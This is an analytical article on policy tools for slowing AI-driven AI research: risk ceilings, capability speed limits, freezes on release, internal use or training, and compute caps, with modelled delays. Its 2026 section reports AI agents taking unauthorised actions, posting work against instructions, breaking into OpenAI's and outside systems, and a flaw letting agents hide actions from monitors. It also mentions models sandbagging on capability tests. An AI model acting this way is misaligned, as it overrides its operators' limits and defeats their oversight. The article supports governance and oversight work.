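A company over the risk ceiling can slow down or make its work safer at the same speed. It might switch to a less efficient but safer kind of model, pay for more monitoring, or withdraw a model it has caught misbehaving. The assessors might also want to see plans for specific emergencies, such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, and a named person with authority to shut off an internal model. Under a fixed limit on research compute, a company gets no credit for these measures. This flexibility is the best argument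 for a ceiling, but it also means that nobody can tell from the rule how much research will slow.

The ceiling's effect depends heavily on whether assessors can estimate such a risk at all. Opinions differ widely. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. An assessor who thought a full-speed takeoff carried a 10 percent risk would calculate an average of 0.2 percent per company-month without any slowing, so under that estimate the ceiling would not require companies to slow down for most of the period.

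Disagreement among assessors still matters when their estimates are averaged, because the highest estimate can dominate the result. If three equally weighted assessors put a company's risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 3 percent, the average is 1.2 percent. That is above 1 percent, so the company must act, although two of the three assessors would have let it continue. The company would therefore have a reason to lobby the most worried assessor. Persuading that assessor to lower the estimate from 3 percent to 2.3 percent would bring the average below 1 percent without any change in the company's work.

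The AI Futures Project expects companies to apply such pressure and concedes that an institution able to withstand it is hard to build. A badly run version could also displace rules that are harder to game. The event itself must also be defined. A threshold of more than a billion deaths is clear, but governments may have lost the ability to intervene long before it is reached. An earlier marker, such as a chief executive no longer being able to turn off the company's own data centre, is more useful but harder to agree on.

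Governments could also abuse the system. The project warns that nobody can prove an assessor's risk estimate was biased, so a hostile government could use these estimates to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute, by contrast, applies equally to every company, and an inspector who ignores a violation leaves evidence. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that if a power to slow research is poorly designed, a government could use it against every company except its favourite. Using the same assessors and weights for every company helps a little, but not if the government has picked assessors who share its preferences.

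### How long a ceiling delays development

Gan works out the delay by dividing the danger into two parts. One comes from operating the current model and adds up for as long as the model is in use. The other comes from each step to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

monthly hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per unit of gain × speed) × e^(−S)

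The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe arrives, and at low values it is close to the monthly probability. Speed here means capability gained per month. Setting the hazard equal to the ceiling and solving for speed gives the fastest pace allowed:

maximum speed = (ceiling × e^S − danger of the current model) / danger per unit of gain

If the maximum speed allowed under the ceiling exceeds the speed the company could reach anyway, the ceiling has no effect. If the current model's risk already reaches the ceiling, the maximum speed is zero, and the company has to wait for safety research to catch up. Between these extremes, the company can advance only as fast as its safety knowledge permits. A ceiling therefore slows AI research less when safety research is going well.

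In Gan's scenario, three companies share a hazard ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent each. If they work at full speed, the hazard reaches that level around month 13, when capability is only about a third of the way through its range. The ceiling changes nothing until then. After that, each company slows just enough to stay at the ceiling and moves the freed research compute to safety research.

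The delay depends on how much protection safety research produces. Nobody has measured this, so Gan fits a value to the AI Futures Project's guess that the risk would fall from 75 to 40 percent. He assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, with no growth in compute, would produce this drop. With the fitted value, a month of safety research at its usual 5 percent share of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The table gives the longest delay to any capability milestone.

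| Productivity of safety research | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half the fitted value | 25 months | 26 months |
| A quarter of the fitted value | 52 months | 53 months |

Gan set the ceiling to produce the 12-month delay, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. He then calculated the longer delays, which hardly change if the takeoff would have taken twice as long but do depend on what else he holds fixed. Gan keeps the assumed risk of a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent whatever the productivity of safety research. If he instead keeps the underlying danger of each model fixed, the delay at half productivity rises from 25 months to about 33.

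Halving the productivity of safety research can more than double the delay because the required amount of safety knowledge is large. Without any protection, operating the final model carries about 57 times the hazard that the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even with every chip devoted to safety, or about 17 months in total. That fits within the 30 months available if an 18-month takeoff can run a year late. Below 57 percent of the fitted productivity, the research takes more than 30 months, and no plan can keep both the ceiling and the one-year limit on delay.

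By the same arithmetic, if one assessor thinks the final model is ten times as dangerous as another does, satisfying the more worried one takes about ten extra months of safety research, again with every chip devoted to it.

A company can lose less time if it does safety research first. The delays in the table are for a company that runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling. Gan also considers one that begins the takeoff period by putting all of its compute into safety research. After 7.5 months, it follows the full-speed path, using 21 percent of its compute for capability research instead of 50 because its total compute has grown. At the fitted productivity, this plan stays within the ceiling and delays every milestone by 7.5 months instead of up to 12. If the company spends a full year on safety research first and puts all spare compute into safety afterwards, it stays within the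 ceiling even at 69 percent of the fitted productivity. These plans work only if what researchers learn from early models still protects later ones. If half of that knowledge lost its value over the takeoff period, even the one-year plan would need slightly more than the fitted productivity to stay within the ceiling.

A government would therefore have to commit to a ceiling without knowing whether the resulting delay would last several months or several years. The delay would be longest when safety research was going badly. Rivals would be catching up, and companies would have the most to gain from a lower risk estimate, so assessors would face the most pressure when accuracy was most important. A long delay is not necessarily safe either, because a lower monthly risk adds up over more months.

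### Limits on capability gains

A capability speed limit caps how much stronger a company's models may become in a given period. Unlike a risk ceiling, it does not require monthly estimates of the chance of catastrophe, and the delay it imposes does not depend on how well safety research is going.

By a rough calculation from Gan's inputs, a limit of, for example, 5 percent of the capability range per month would have no effect for about the first year, because full-speed progress is slower than that. The last 70 percent of the range would then take about 14 months instead of six, and the whole takeoff about 26 months instead of 18. Almost all of the added time comes when the feedback is strongest. The limit would not slow a company whose research never accelerated that much.

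A limit on capability gains needs a reliable measure of capability. The AI Futures Project suggests an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It also suggests keeping some of the tests private so that companies cannot train for them. Outsiders would need to test internal models as well as released ones. A company might train its models to underperform on the tests, but the project thinks reviewers could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and using AI to search the company's work for signs of it.

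Capability also tends to increase in jumps, so a regulator may learn that a model has exceeded the limit only after the company has trained it. The only remedy then is to keep the model out of use until enough time has passed. In practice, the limit would become a hold on internal deployment, and it would likewise need someone who can enforce it.

Forethought proposes that each company work out how fast it could improve its models while its existing safety procedures still functioned, then commit not to go faster. When progress is faster, a company must repeat its safety tests more often, get outside approval more quickly and discover unexpected risks in less time. Employees also have less time to speak up if they see the company breaking its own rules.

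A company can easily escape a limit of this kind. Forethought allows an exception if keeping to the limit would leave the company behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, and the company can also write a new policy with a higher limit. The exception makes sense for a single company, since slowing down alone might give the lead to a less cautious rival. But if every company considers its rivals less cautious, all of them can claim the exception. Chan and colleagues list limits on capability gains among the conditions that governments could place on continued development or deployment. Such conditions would bind all rivals in the same country.

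*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives the best theoretical argument for a speed limit, using an economic model with no estimates for AI. In the model, a company chooses the scale of a technology in each period and can never reduce it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful at every scale, and nobody knows which at the start. Scaling up and waiting both provide information, but scaling up is risky because the company cannot undo it, and waiting delays the benefits. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it tends to go too fast because it gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad.

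The regulator first asks what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The answer is a path, c(t), which shifts as evidence comes in. An adaptive speed limit makes this path the maximum:

- if the company's scale at time t is no higher than c(t), it pays nothing;
- if the scale is higher, it pays an infinite penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company secretly knows and however skewed its incentives are. No rule can guarantee a better outcome than the regulator's own plan, because the company may know nothing the regulator doesn't. They also prove that under this rule, the company's private knowledge never makes the outcome worse than that. If the company stays below the limit, it does so because waiting preserves the option of avoiding harm, which society values at least as much as the company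 does.

They also show that, with a finite number of possible scales, this is the only rule that has the best worst case and never gives the regulator reason to switch to a better one. New evidence could make a fixed schedule pointless, and companies that expected the regulator to give in could plan around it. An adaptive limit already includes the response to new evidence. The results also hold if time allows society to make a harmful technology safe, even if that takes longer at larger scales.

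The model leaves out some of the hardest parts of the AI case. It has one company and no rivals, so it does not cover what happens when a foreign competitor ignores the limit. In the model, the regulator can always see how far the technology has scaled, whereas a real regulator would have to get this information from inside the company. The regulator also has to estimate how likely and how serious the harm is to calculate c(t), so setting the speed has the same problem as setting a risk ceiling, which is that both depend on subjective estimates.

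## Freezes on release, internal use and selected training

A freeze stops one activity, either for a fixed period or until the company meets a condition. It requires no estimate of monthly risk or of how fast capability is growing. A release freeze keeps a new model from the public, an internal-use freeze keeps it from the company's own staff, and a training freeze stops a particular kind of training while other work continues. News reports often call all three "pauses", but the three types affect the research feedback loop very differently.

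### Keeping a new model from the public

A release freeze does not directly lower any term in Gan's speed equation. The company keeps all its chips and its researchers can still use the new model, so AI-driven AI research continues.

A release freeze also widens the gap between internal and public models. Suppose a government bans new releases in month 12 of Gan's 18-month takeoff period. By the equation and his assumed inputs, the best internal model would lead the best public one by about 20 percent of the capability range in month 15 and about 70 percent in month 18. People outside the company would be judging AI progress by a model that its researchers had already replaced. The AI Futures Project would prefer a "negative internal-public gap", in which the public gets each model before researchers may use it, because this helps society respond. It expects a rule on the age of research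 models to create such a gap.

A release freeze could even speed up research. Serving customers takes compute, and a company that cannot sell its newest model might give some of that compute to its researchers. In Gan's scenario, capability research uses 50 percent of compute and serving customers uses 45 percent. If 20 percentage points moved from customers to research, research would have 70 percent of compute and go about 18 percent faster for the same model and date.

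The effect on the whole takeoff period, T months long, follows from the speed equation. Because compute doubles every six months and the research elasticity is one half, compute growth alone doubles research speed every 12 months. The new path has to accumulate as much research as the old one, so

√0.7 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = √0.5 × (2^(18/12) − 1)

which gives T = 16.2 months. A freeze intended to gain time would have shortened the takeoff by almost two months.

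Withholding a new model need not shift compute away from customers, because older models can keep serving them and the company has a commercial reason to let them. The shift would also take almost half of the compute that customers had been using. It becomes more likely if customers leave for a rival's newer model and the company has chips to spare. Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would prevent it.

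Over a longer period, a release freeze might slow research by reducing the revenue that pays for new chips, an effect Gan's equation leaves out. The freeze could also slow rivals by preventing them from training their own models on the outputs of the unreleased one. The AI Futures Project gives such copying as one reason slower American development would also slow China. A release freeze might therefore hold back a company's competitors more than the company itself. The freeze is better suited to stopping outsiders from misusing a dangerous model than to slowing the research that produces the next one.

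### Freezing internal use or training

An internal-use freeze lowers the productivity term, but a short one has little effect in Gan's scenario. The research model improves a little every day, so during a one-month freeze researchers use a model that is at most a month old, and they switch to the newest as soon as the freeze ends. The table shows how much a one-month freeze would delay the end of the takeoff period, calculated from the speed equation and the same assumed inputs.

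| What stops for one month | Delay if it starts with the takeoff period | Delay if it starts at half of the capability range, about month 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of new models | None | None |
| Internal use of newer models | A few hours | About 3 days |
| All capability research | About 11 days | About 26 days |

Even stopping all capability research delays the company by less than a month, because its compute keeps growing in the meantime. The compute that builds up during a restriction, called a compute overhang, allows faster progress once the restriction ends.

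A lasting freeze on internal use would slow the takeoff much more. If researchers had to keep using the first Automated Coder throughout, the takeoff would last about 30 months instead of 18. If the freeze began at the halfway point, the takeoff would last just under 20 months, because the frozen model would already be strong at research and compute would still be growing. These figures probably understate the effect of a well-timed freeze. Real models arrive in steps, and a freeze that begins just before a large step would hold back more than a month of gradual improvement.

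A training freeze is harder to represent in the equation, which treats all compute for capability research alike. Research slows at once if the freed chips sit idle or go to customers. If researchers use them for small experiments or to train other models, no term in the equation falls immediately. Research slows later, because improvements found during the freeze cannot go into the next frontier model until its training resumes.

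The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would close off these other uses with a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, including those of internal models. One way to enforce the pause is to require companies to either use their compute to serve outside customers or leave it idle. The project thinks the US government could impose this with little setup time, but sees it as a stopgap. Some progress would continue, because companies could generate training data before the pause for use afterwards, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Even so, the measure is close to the full halt that an intermediate response is supposed to avoid.

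A release freeze is the easiest to enforce, because anyone can see when a company puts a new model on sale. Enforcing a freeze on internal use or training requires an inspector inside the company. But a release freeze does the least to slow AI-driven AI research, because the company can still train new models and use them in its own research.

### The freezes of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic imposed all three kinds of freeze on themselves in 2026. The first was on internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model repeatedly took actions that its instructions or restrictions did not allow, and OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these actions. OpenAI suspended internal access.

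OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions. It restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on July 20, but did not say how long the suspension lasted. OpenAI tested the new safeguards itself by rerunning the model in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

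Before the suspension, the model had found a better way to train small language models and posted it publicly against its instructions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but others had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries in a public training contest cited it. An internal-use freeze stops a model from contributing further to research, but the results it has already produced remain in use.

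The next freeze came after OpenAI discovered a more serious incident on July 20. Its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the same episode as their break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service that its training relied on, then restored it with far more restrictions. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced a pause in training.

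The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, up to 39 days after it discovered the breach. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

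OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as its framework required, and that it had voluntarily told the White House. Work on Astra had to move to more secure environments, with safety and alignment research going first. On September 1, OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

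OpenAI paused again that month, for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that reinforcement learning and internal inference (running its frontier models inside the company) resumed on October 1. The September pause therefore froze both training and internal use.

Reports differ on what prompted the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) traces it to a research model that gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September. The second explanation fits the dates better, since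 a pause that began 11 days before October 1 would have started on September 20, five days before the disclosure about federal websites.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the weaknesses they found before restarting. It announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks later. The company had already said it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

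At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version from before the later stages of training, for further training, so the freeze stopped the release but let development continue. The Straits Times and Tribune reports on the October restart give no new release date for the model.

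Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's view in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Less than two weeks later, in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for several weeks. Anthropic had already disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during evaluations. The pause covered only the riskier environments, so other training could continue.

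### How much research the freezes delayed

A company can impose a targeted freeze quickly. OpenAI shut down part of its training system on the day it discovered the July breach, and within a week its August 7 restrictions had changed how it used its chips. A government with the legal powers already in place could presumably get a similar response at an alert tier.

An alert tier for research acceleration would have different triggers, however. Security failures and cyber capabilities prompted OpenAI's freezes, although the company said rapid progress in its internal research added to the urgency. A tier based on research speed would require a company to stop work when nothing had visibly gone wrong. Axios reports that employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter acknowledge that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. That pressure would be harder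 to resist without a recent breach to justify stopping.

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified the delays. The closest public measure is of compute. After the July shutdown, the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. In the week after August 7, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. OpenAI says this increase offset about 85 percent of the Astra-class decline.

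Together, these percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. With a research elasticity of one half, the fall in compute alone would slow research by about 1 percent. OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will flow to other research. This reallocation is the main weakness of a selective training freeze, and in this case it was observed inside a company rather than assumed in a model.

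The true delay could be much larger than 1 percent. Researchers may learn less about the next frontier model from an experiment on an older model than from the Astra experiment it replaced. Many Astra workloads had also yet to move to more secure environments on August 18, so some projects may have lost more than the two weeks of the official pause. Most of the Astra-class reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 tested safety and security improvements. That compute remained in the total, but its change of purpose would count as a lower research share in Gan's equation.

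Other figures suggest that AI-driven research continued during the freeze. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, up from less than one before June. Neither figure measures research speed. OpenAI's compute had also grown, and some of the experiments may have concerned safety. Both figures might have been higher without the freeze, but they make it unlikely that pausing one kind of training brought research close to a standstill.

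The speed equation gives a rough estimate of the delay from a pause as long as September's. If a company stopped all capability research for 11 days during Gan's takeoff period, it would delay the end of that period by about four days if it paused at the start, or about nine days if it paused halfway through. OpenAI is not in that period, since it has not fully automated software engineering, and the calculation leaves out the time its engineers spent on repairs. Still, pauses this short can make time for repairs without much effect on when more powerful systems arrive.

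Unlike a two-week pause, monitoring that remains after a freeze could slow research for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute being monitored. This is much less than 20 percent of all the company's compute, as Constantin's report presented it. For example, if monitored inference made up half of research compute and the monitoring came out of the other half, it would use about a tenth of research compute and, at an elasticity of one half, slow research by around 5 percent.

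OpenAI decided when each freeze could end, and in its accounts it names no outside body that had to approve a restart. In a separate pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes. A regulator that required repairs before a restart would need someone to test those repairs first.

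Companies could measure the delay much better than this by comparing the planned dates of their large training runs with the actual ones. They could also report how much compute went to capability research, safety research and customers before, during and after a freeze. An embedded evaluator could check both sets of figures without publishing the companies' plans.

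## Caps on training compute and its growth

When OpenAI froze some of its training in August, it moved most of the affected compute to other models. A compute cap instead limits how much compute a company can use. A government could cap the size of a single training run, a company's total compute, or the yearly growth of either.

### What each cap leaves free

Existing laws use training compute as a threshold for imposing requirements, whereas a cap would forbid training runs above a set size. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the example of the EU's AI Act, which puts requirements on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations but lets providers that take on these duties train models of any size.

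A cap on single training runs requires a rule about what counts as part of a run. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal by Aguirre, gives an example limit of 10^27 training operations. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 100,000 of them could reach this limit in about four months at full efficiency. Under the proposal, fine-tuning counts toward a model's total. Otherwise, a company could train a model up to the cap and then keep improving it in separate runs. If a small model is trained on a larger one's outputs, the larger model's compute also counts toward the small model's total.

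The proposal does not count trials that people judge unsuccessful and discard. That makes sense for a rule about how powerful a finished model may be, but it does not restrict most of the research feedback loop. A company could run any number of small experiments designed by its research agents, as long as no single model exceeded the limit.

A cap on the size of training runs may leave most research compute unaffected. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about 10 percent of research and development compute. The figure comes mainly from an estimate for one laboratory in one year, so it could be well off for other companies. If it is right, even a complete ban on final runs would let companies raise the compute for everything else by about 11 percent. A cap would still limit how much capability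 a company can gain from scale, and it would hinder research that only works at scale. Felipecalerof gives the example of reasoning models, which would not have worked meaningfully at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, however many experiments researchers had run.

A cap on total compute covers experiments, agents and training runs together, but the company still decides how to divide it among them and its customers. In Gan's scenario, research gets 50 percent of a company's compute. If the company stopped serving customers, it could raise that share to 95 percent and lose 47 percent of its total compute without slowing its research. It would also lose its income, which makes this unlikely. A smaller shift toward research would still weaken the cap, unless the research share were also limited.

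Felipecalerof would instead cap each company's research and development compute directly, year by year. This stops companies from shifting compute from serving customers to research, but an inspector has to decide what counts as research. Generating synthetic training data is one unclear case. Under the proposal, compute counts as research if the company controls it, even if it buys the compute from someone else, and the output benefits the company's research in some way.

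A per-company cap also leaves out compute held elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that frontier laboratories do not yet use most AI compute. A company might also split itself into several legal entities to get several allowances. Even if nobody cheats, a cap that only the leaders reach lets their followers catch up, and published research would keep spreading between them. *Our latest work* also lists a finding that open models trail the best closed ones by four months.

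A growth cap lets a company keep the compute it has and limits only what it adds, so it is the easiest of the three to accept and the slowest to have any effect.

### The growth cap in Gan's scenario

The speed equation in Gan's paper on risk ceilings gives estimates of the delay from a growth cap that starts at the Automated Coder. Gan does not report these estimates. They use his assumed inputs and are no more reliable than those inputs.

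In the equation, the productivity of the research model depends only on how capable it is. A slower company goes through the same sequence of research models and spends longer with each. The whole takeoff period therefore needs a fixed amount of research input, equal to what the company could supply in 31.7 months if its compute never grew. Now let compute double every d months. At a research elasticity of one half, the input supplied per month doubles every 2d months, and the takeoff period ends at the month T for which

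(2d / ln 2) × (2^(T/2d) − 1) = 31.7

If compute doubles every six months, the takeoff time T is 18 months, as Gan assumes. If a cap stretches the doubling time to 12 months, T is about 22.5 months. If compute stops growing, T is 31.7 months. The table also shows results for two other elasticities, with the equation refitted for each so that T is still 18 months without a cap.

| Growth of total compute | Elasticity of one quarter | Elasticity of one half | Elasticity of one |
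|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 20.3 months | 22.5 months | 26.0 months |
| No growth | 23.6 months | 31.7 months | 60.6 months |

So halving the growth rate gives a delay of two to eight months, and stopping growth gives a delay of anywhere from under six months to three and a half years. The second range is very wide because it depends on one input that nobody outside the companies has measured well.

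The cap takes effect slowly because the existing chips stay in use. One month after the doubling time goes from 6 to 12 months, the company has 94 percent of the compute it would otherwise have had, falling to 71 percent after six months and 50 percent after a year. With the same research model, its research would run at 97, 84 and 71 percent of the uncapped speed at those times. The quality of its research model also falls behind, but that loss builds up gradually too. A rule that exempted data centres already under construction would take effect even more slowly.

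Capping growth at one doubling per year delays the company about as much over the whole period as halving its research share on the first day, but more of the delay comes near the end, where the feedback is strongest. The upper half of the capability range takes 2.9 months at full speed, 3.3 with a halved research share, 4.2 under the growth cap, and 7.6 with no growth at all.

This depends on starting early. Suppose the government bans all further compute growth in month 15, when the company is halfway through the capability range. By then the company has almost six times the compute it started with and needs only three more months to cover the rest, so the ban delays it by about eight days. If compute had stopped growing a year before the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived, the company would have reached the Automated Coder later and had a quarter as much compute for the takeoff,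 which would then have lasted about 63 months.

A growth cap is most useful when the evidence of acceleration is weakest and nearly useless once that evidence is strong. It should therefore take effect at a low alert tier or before any tier is reached. At a high tier, a government that wanted to act through compute would have to take away some of what is already in use.

A growth cap has one advantage over a limit on the share of compute used for research. Gan notes that a company under a share limit could buy more chips to restore its research speed, just as a factory with a limit on pollution per unit can produce more units. A cap on total compute or its growth prevents this, but it also leaves fewer chips for customers and safety researchers. Felipecalerof objects to data centre moratoriums, the bluntest form of growth cap, because they would hold back ordinary use of weaker AI and specialised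 scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as much as the research that causes concern.

### Whether research needs compute

A compute cap slows research only if researchers cannot make do with less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute past discoveries used. It catalogues 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage of training, that were used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, it uses the original paper to estimate the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

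He then tested how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted under each of two caps, one on total operations, set at the compute used to train GPT-2, and one on hardware, set at the equivalent of eight H100s. Each cap would still have allowed about half. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about 4 × 10^19 operations for all the experiments in its original paper, on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the 36 used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be shown to work without a long training run. Some of these did need a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

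Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This seems right for caps anywhere near today's levels, but the number of innovations that would survive a cap is a poor guide to how much it would slow progress, for reasons Barnett mostly gives himself. Published papers leave out failed experiments. They often test an idea on small models, and somebody else later confirms it on large ones. The count also omits closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning that companies now rely on. Finally, it treats all innovations as equal, so losing half of them could mean losing much more or much less than half of the progress.

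Barnett's test also differs from a real cap because it checks whether each innovation fits under the limit on its own, while a company under a total cap would have to fit all of its projects, including the failed ones, under the same limit. However, researchers with less compute would probably run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

The compute used to develop algorithmic innovations has also grown, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4) among those that used more than a negligible amount. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress. Such caps would be a tenth to a hundredth of what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

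#### Counting experiments

Barnett's data cannot show whether more researchers could make up for a lack of compute, which matters a great deal once AI systems can act as researchers. Historical data on this question give opposite answers depending on how one counts.

One way to measure compute is to count raw operations. By the figure Barnett uses, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much training compute each year as the year before, and companies have responded by buying far more of it. Measured this way, compute and researchers look like substitutes, because companies shift towards whichever gets cheaper. If they are substitutes, a company with millions of automated researchers could work around a shortage of compute for experiments by having them think harder about each experiment.

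The other way is to count experiments at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest model. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper, so the cost of each such experiment roughly triples every year. Companies have kept paying for them, which suggests they could not replace these experiments with more thinking. If so, compute limits the pace of research, and capping it would slow research a lot.

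The right count depends on whether results from small models hold for large ones. Barnett's trend is weak evidence that they often do, because the published experiments grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while the largest runs grew by a factor of four. But his data leave out confirmation at scale, which is what the second count concerns. Chan and colleagues also left open whether small-model results hold at scale. Automated researchers run on chips too, so a cap on total compute limits both inputs under either count.

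#### Newer estimates

A more recent forum post, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, finds a stronger effect than Gan's equation. It uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to compare two cases. When a company reaches a milestone, its research and development compute is either frozen at the existing level or cut to a tenth of that and then frozen. The cut applies equally to experiments, research agents and final training runs. At the median, the cut makes the rest of the takeoff about six times slower than with the freeze alone, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. In Gan's equation, a tenfold cut at an elasticity of one half makes it only √10, or 3.2, times slower.

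The post's estimate is larger because it includes two effects of reduced compute. A company with a tenth of the compute discovers algorithms more slowly, and it also turns them into better models more slowly, because better algorithms improve a model only when the company uses compute to train with them. Progress drops tenfold at first, then partly recovers as algorithms keep improving and each training operation achieves more.

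Two quantities determine where it settles. One is e, the elasticity of research effort to compute. The other is β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the formula of Chan and colleagues. Working through the post's assumptions gives a lasting slowdown of

N = 10^((e + β) / (1 + β))

If ideas barely get harder to find, β is near zero and N is about 10^e, the direct effect on research. If they get harder very quickly, N approaches the full factor of 10. With e = 0.5 and β = 1, N is 5.6, close to the post's median.

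These estimates are still judgments. The elasticity in the model comes from a poll of AI researchers, and most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The post suggests that a real cut would slow progress more than estimated, because the estimates assume that a company never has to train an AI model from scratch again.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) studies how compute growth affects time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In its theoretical model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The paper tests one prediction of this model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds a roughly straight-line relationship between the logarithms of training compute and time horizon. This supports the link between compute and capability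 within a family, but it is much weaker support for the claim that algorithmic progress would slow too, which a growth cap relies on.

If the proportional rule held throughout the takeoff period, yearly doubling of compute would stretch 18 months of progress to 36 months, compared with 22.5 months under Gan's equation. The estimates differ because the proportional rule ties progress to the growth of compute, so a company whose compute stopped growing would stop progressing. In Gan's equation, research speed depends on the amount of compute, so the company's existing chips would keep producing progress. Past data don't show which is more accurate for a takeoff period, because people still did most of the research in the years they cover.

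On balance, the evidence suggests that deep cuts in training compute would slow AI-driven AI research, and that limiting compute growth would slow it modestly. It is not enough to predict how many months of delay a particular cap would produce.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed cap on training compute becomes looser every year because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Barnett estimates that it falls by a factor of about three each year, and the paper on time horizons puts the factor at about 3.5. At a factor of three, a training run of 10^27 operations two years from now would match a run of 9 × 10^27 today.

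Training compute has doubled about twice a year, and better algorithms have added the equivalent of about 1.6 more doublings a year. Freezing the size of the largest training run stops only the growth in compute, so combined progress falls by a little over half, from about 3.6 doublings a year to 1.6. But if AI-driven research triples the speed of algorithmic progress, algorithms alone will add 4.8 doublings a year, more than the combined total before the cap. A run-size cap therefore stops being enough once the research feedback loop takes hold. A cap on research compute would remain more effective because it limits the research that produces new algorithms.

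To keep capability constant, a government would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, and it would soon be regulating universities and small companies. Felipecalerof argues that any fixed ceiling becomes harder to enforce over time, because as reaching it gets cheaper, more actors can pass it and each has more to gain from doing so.

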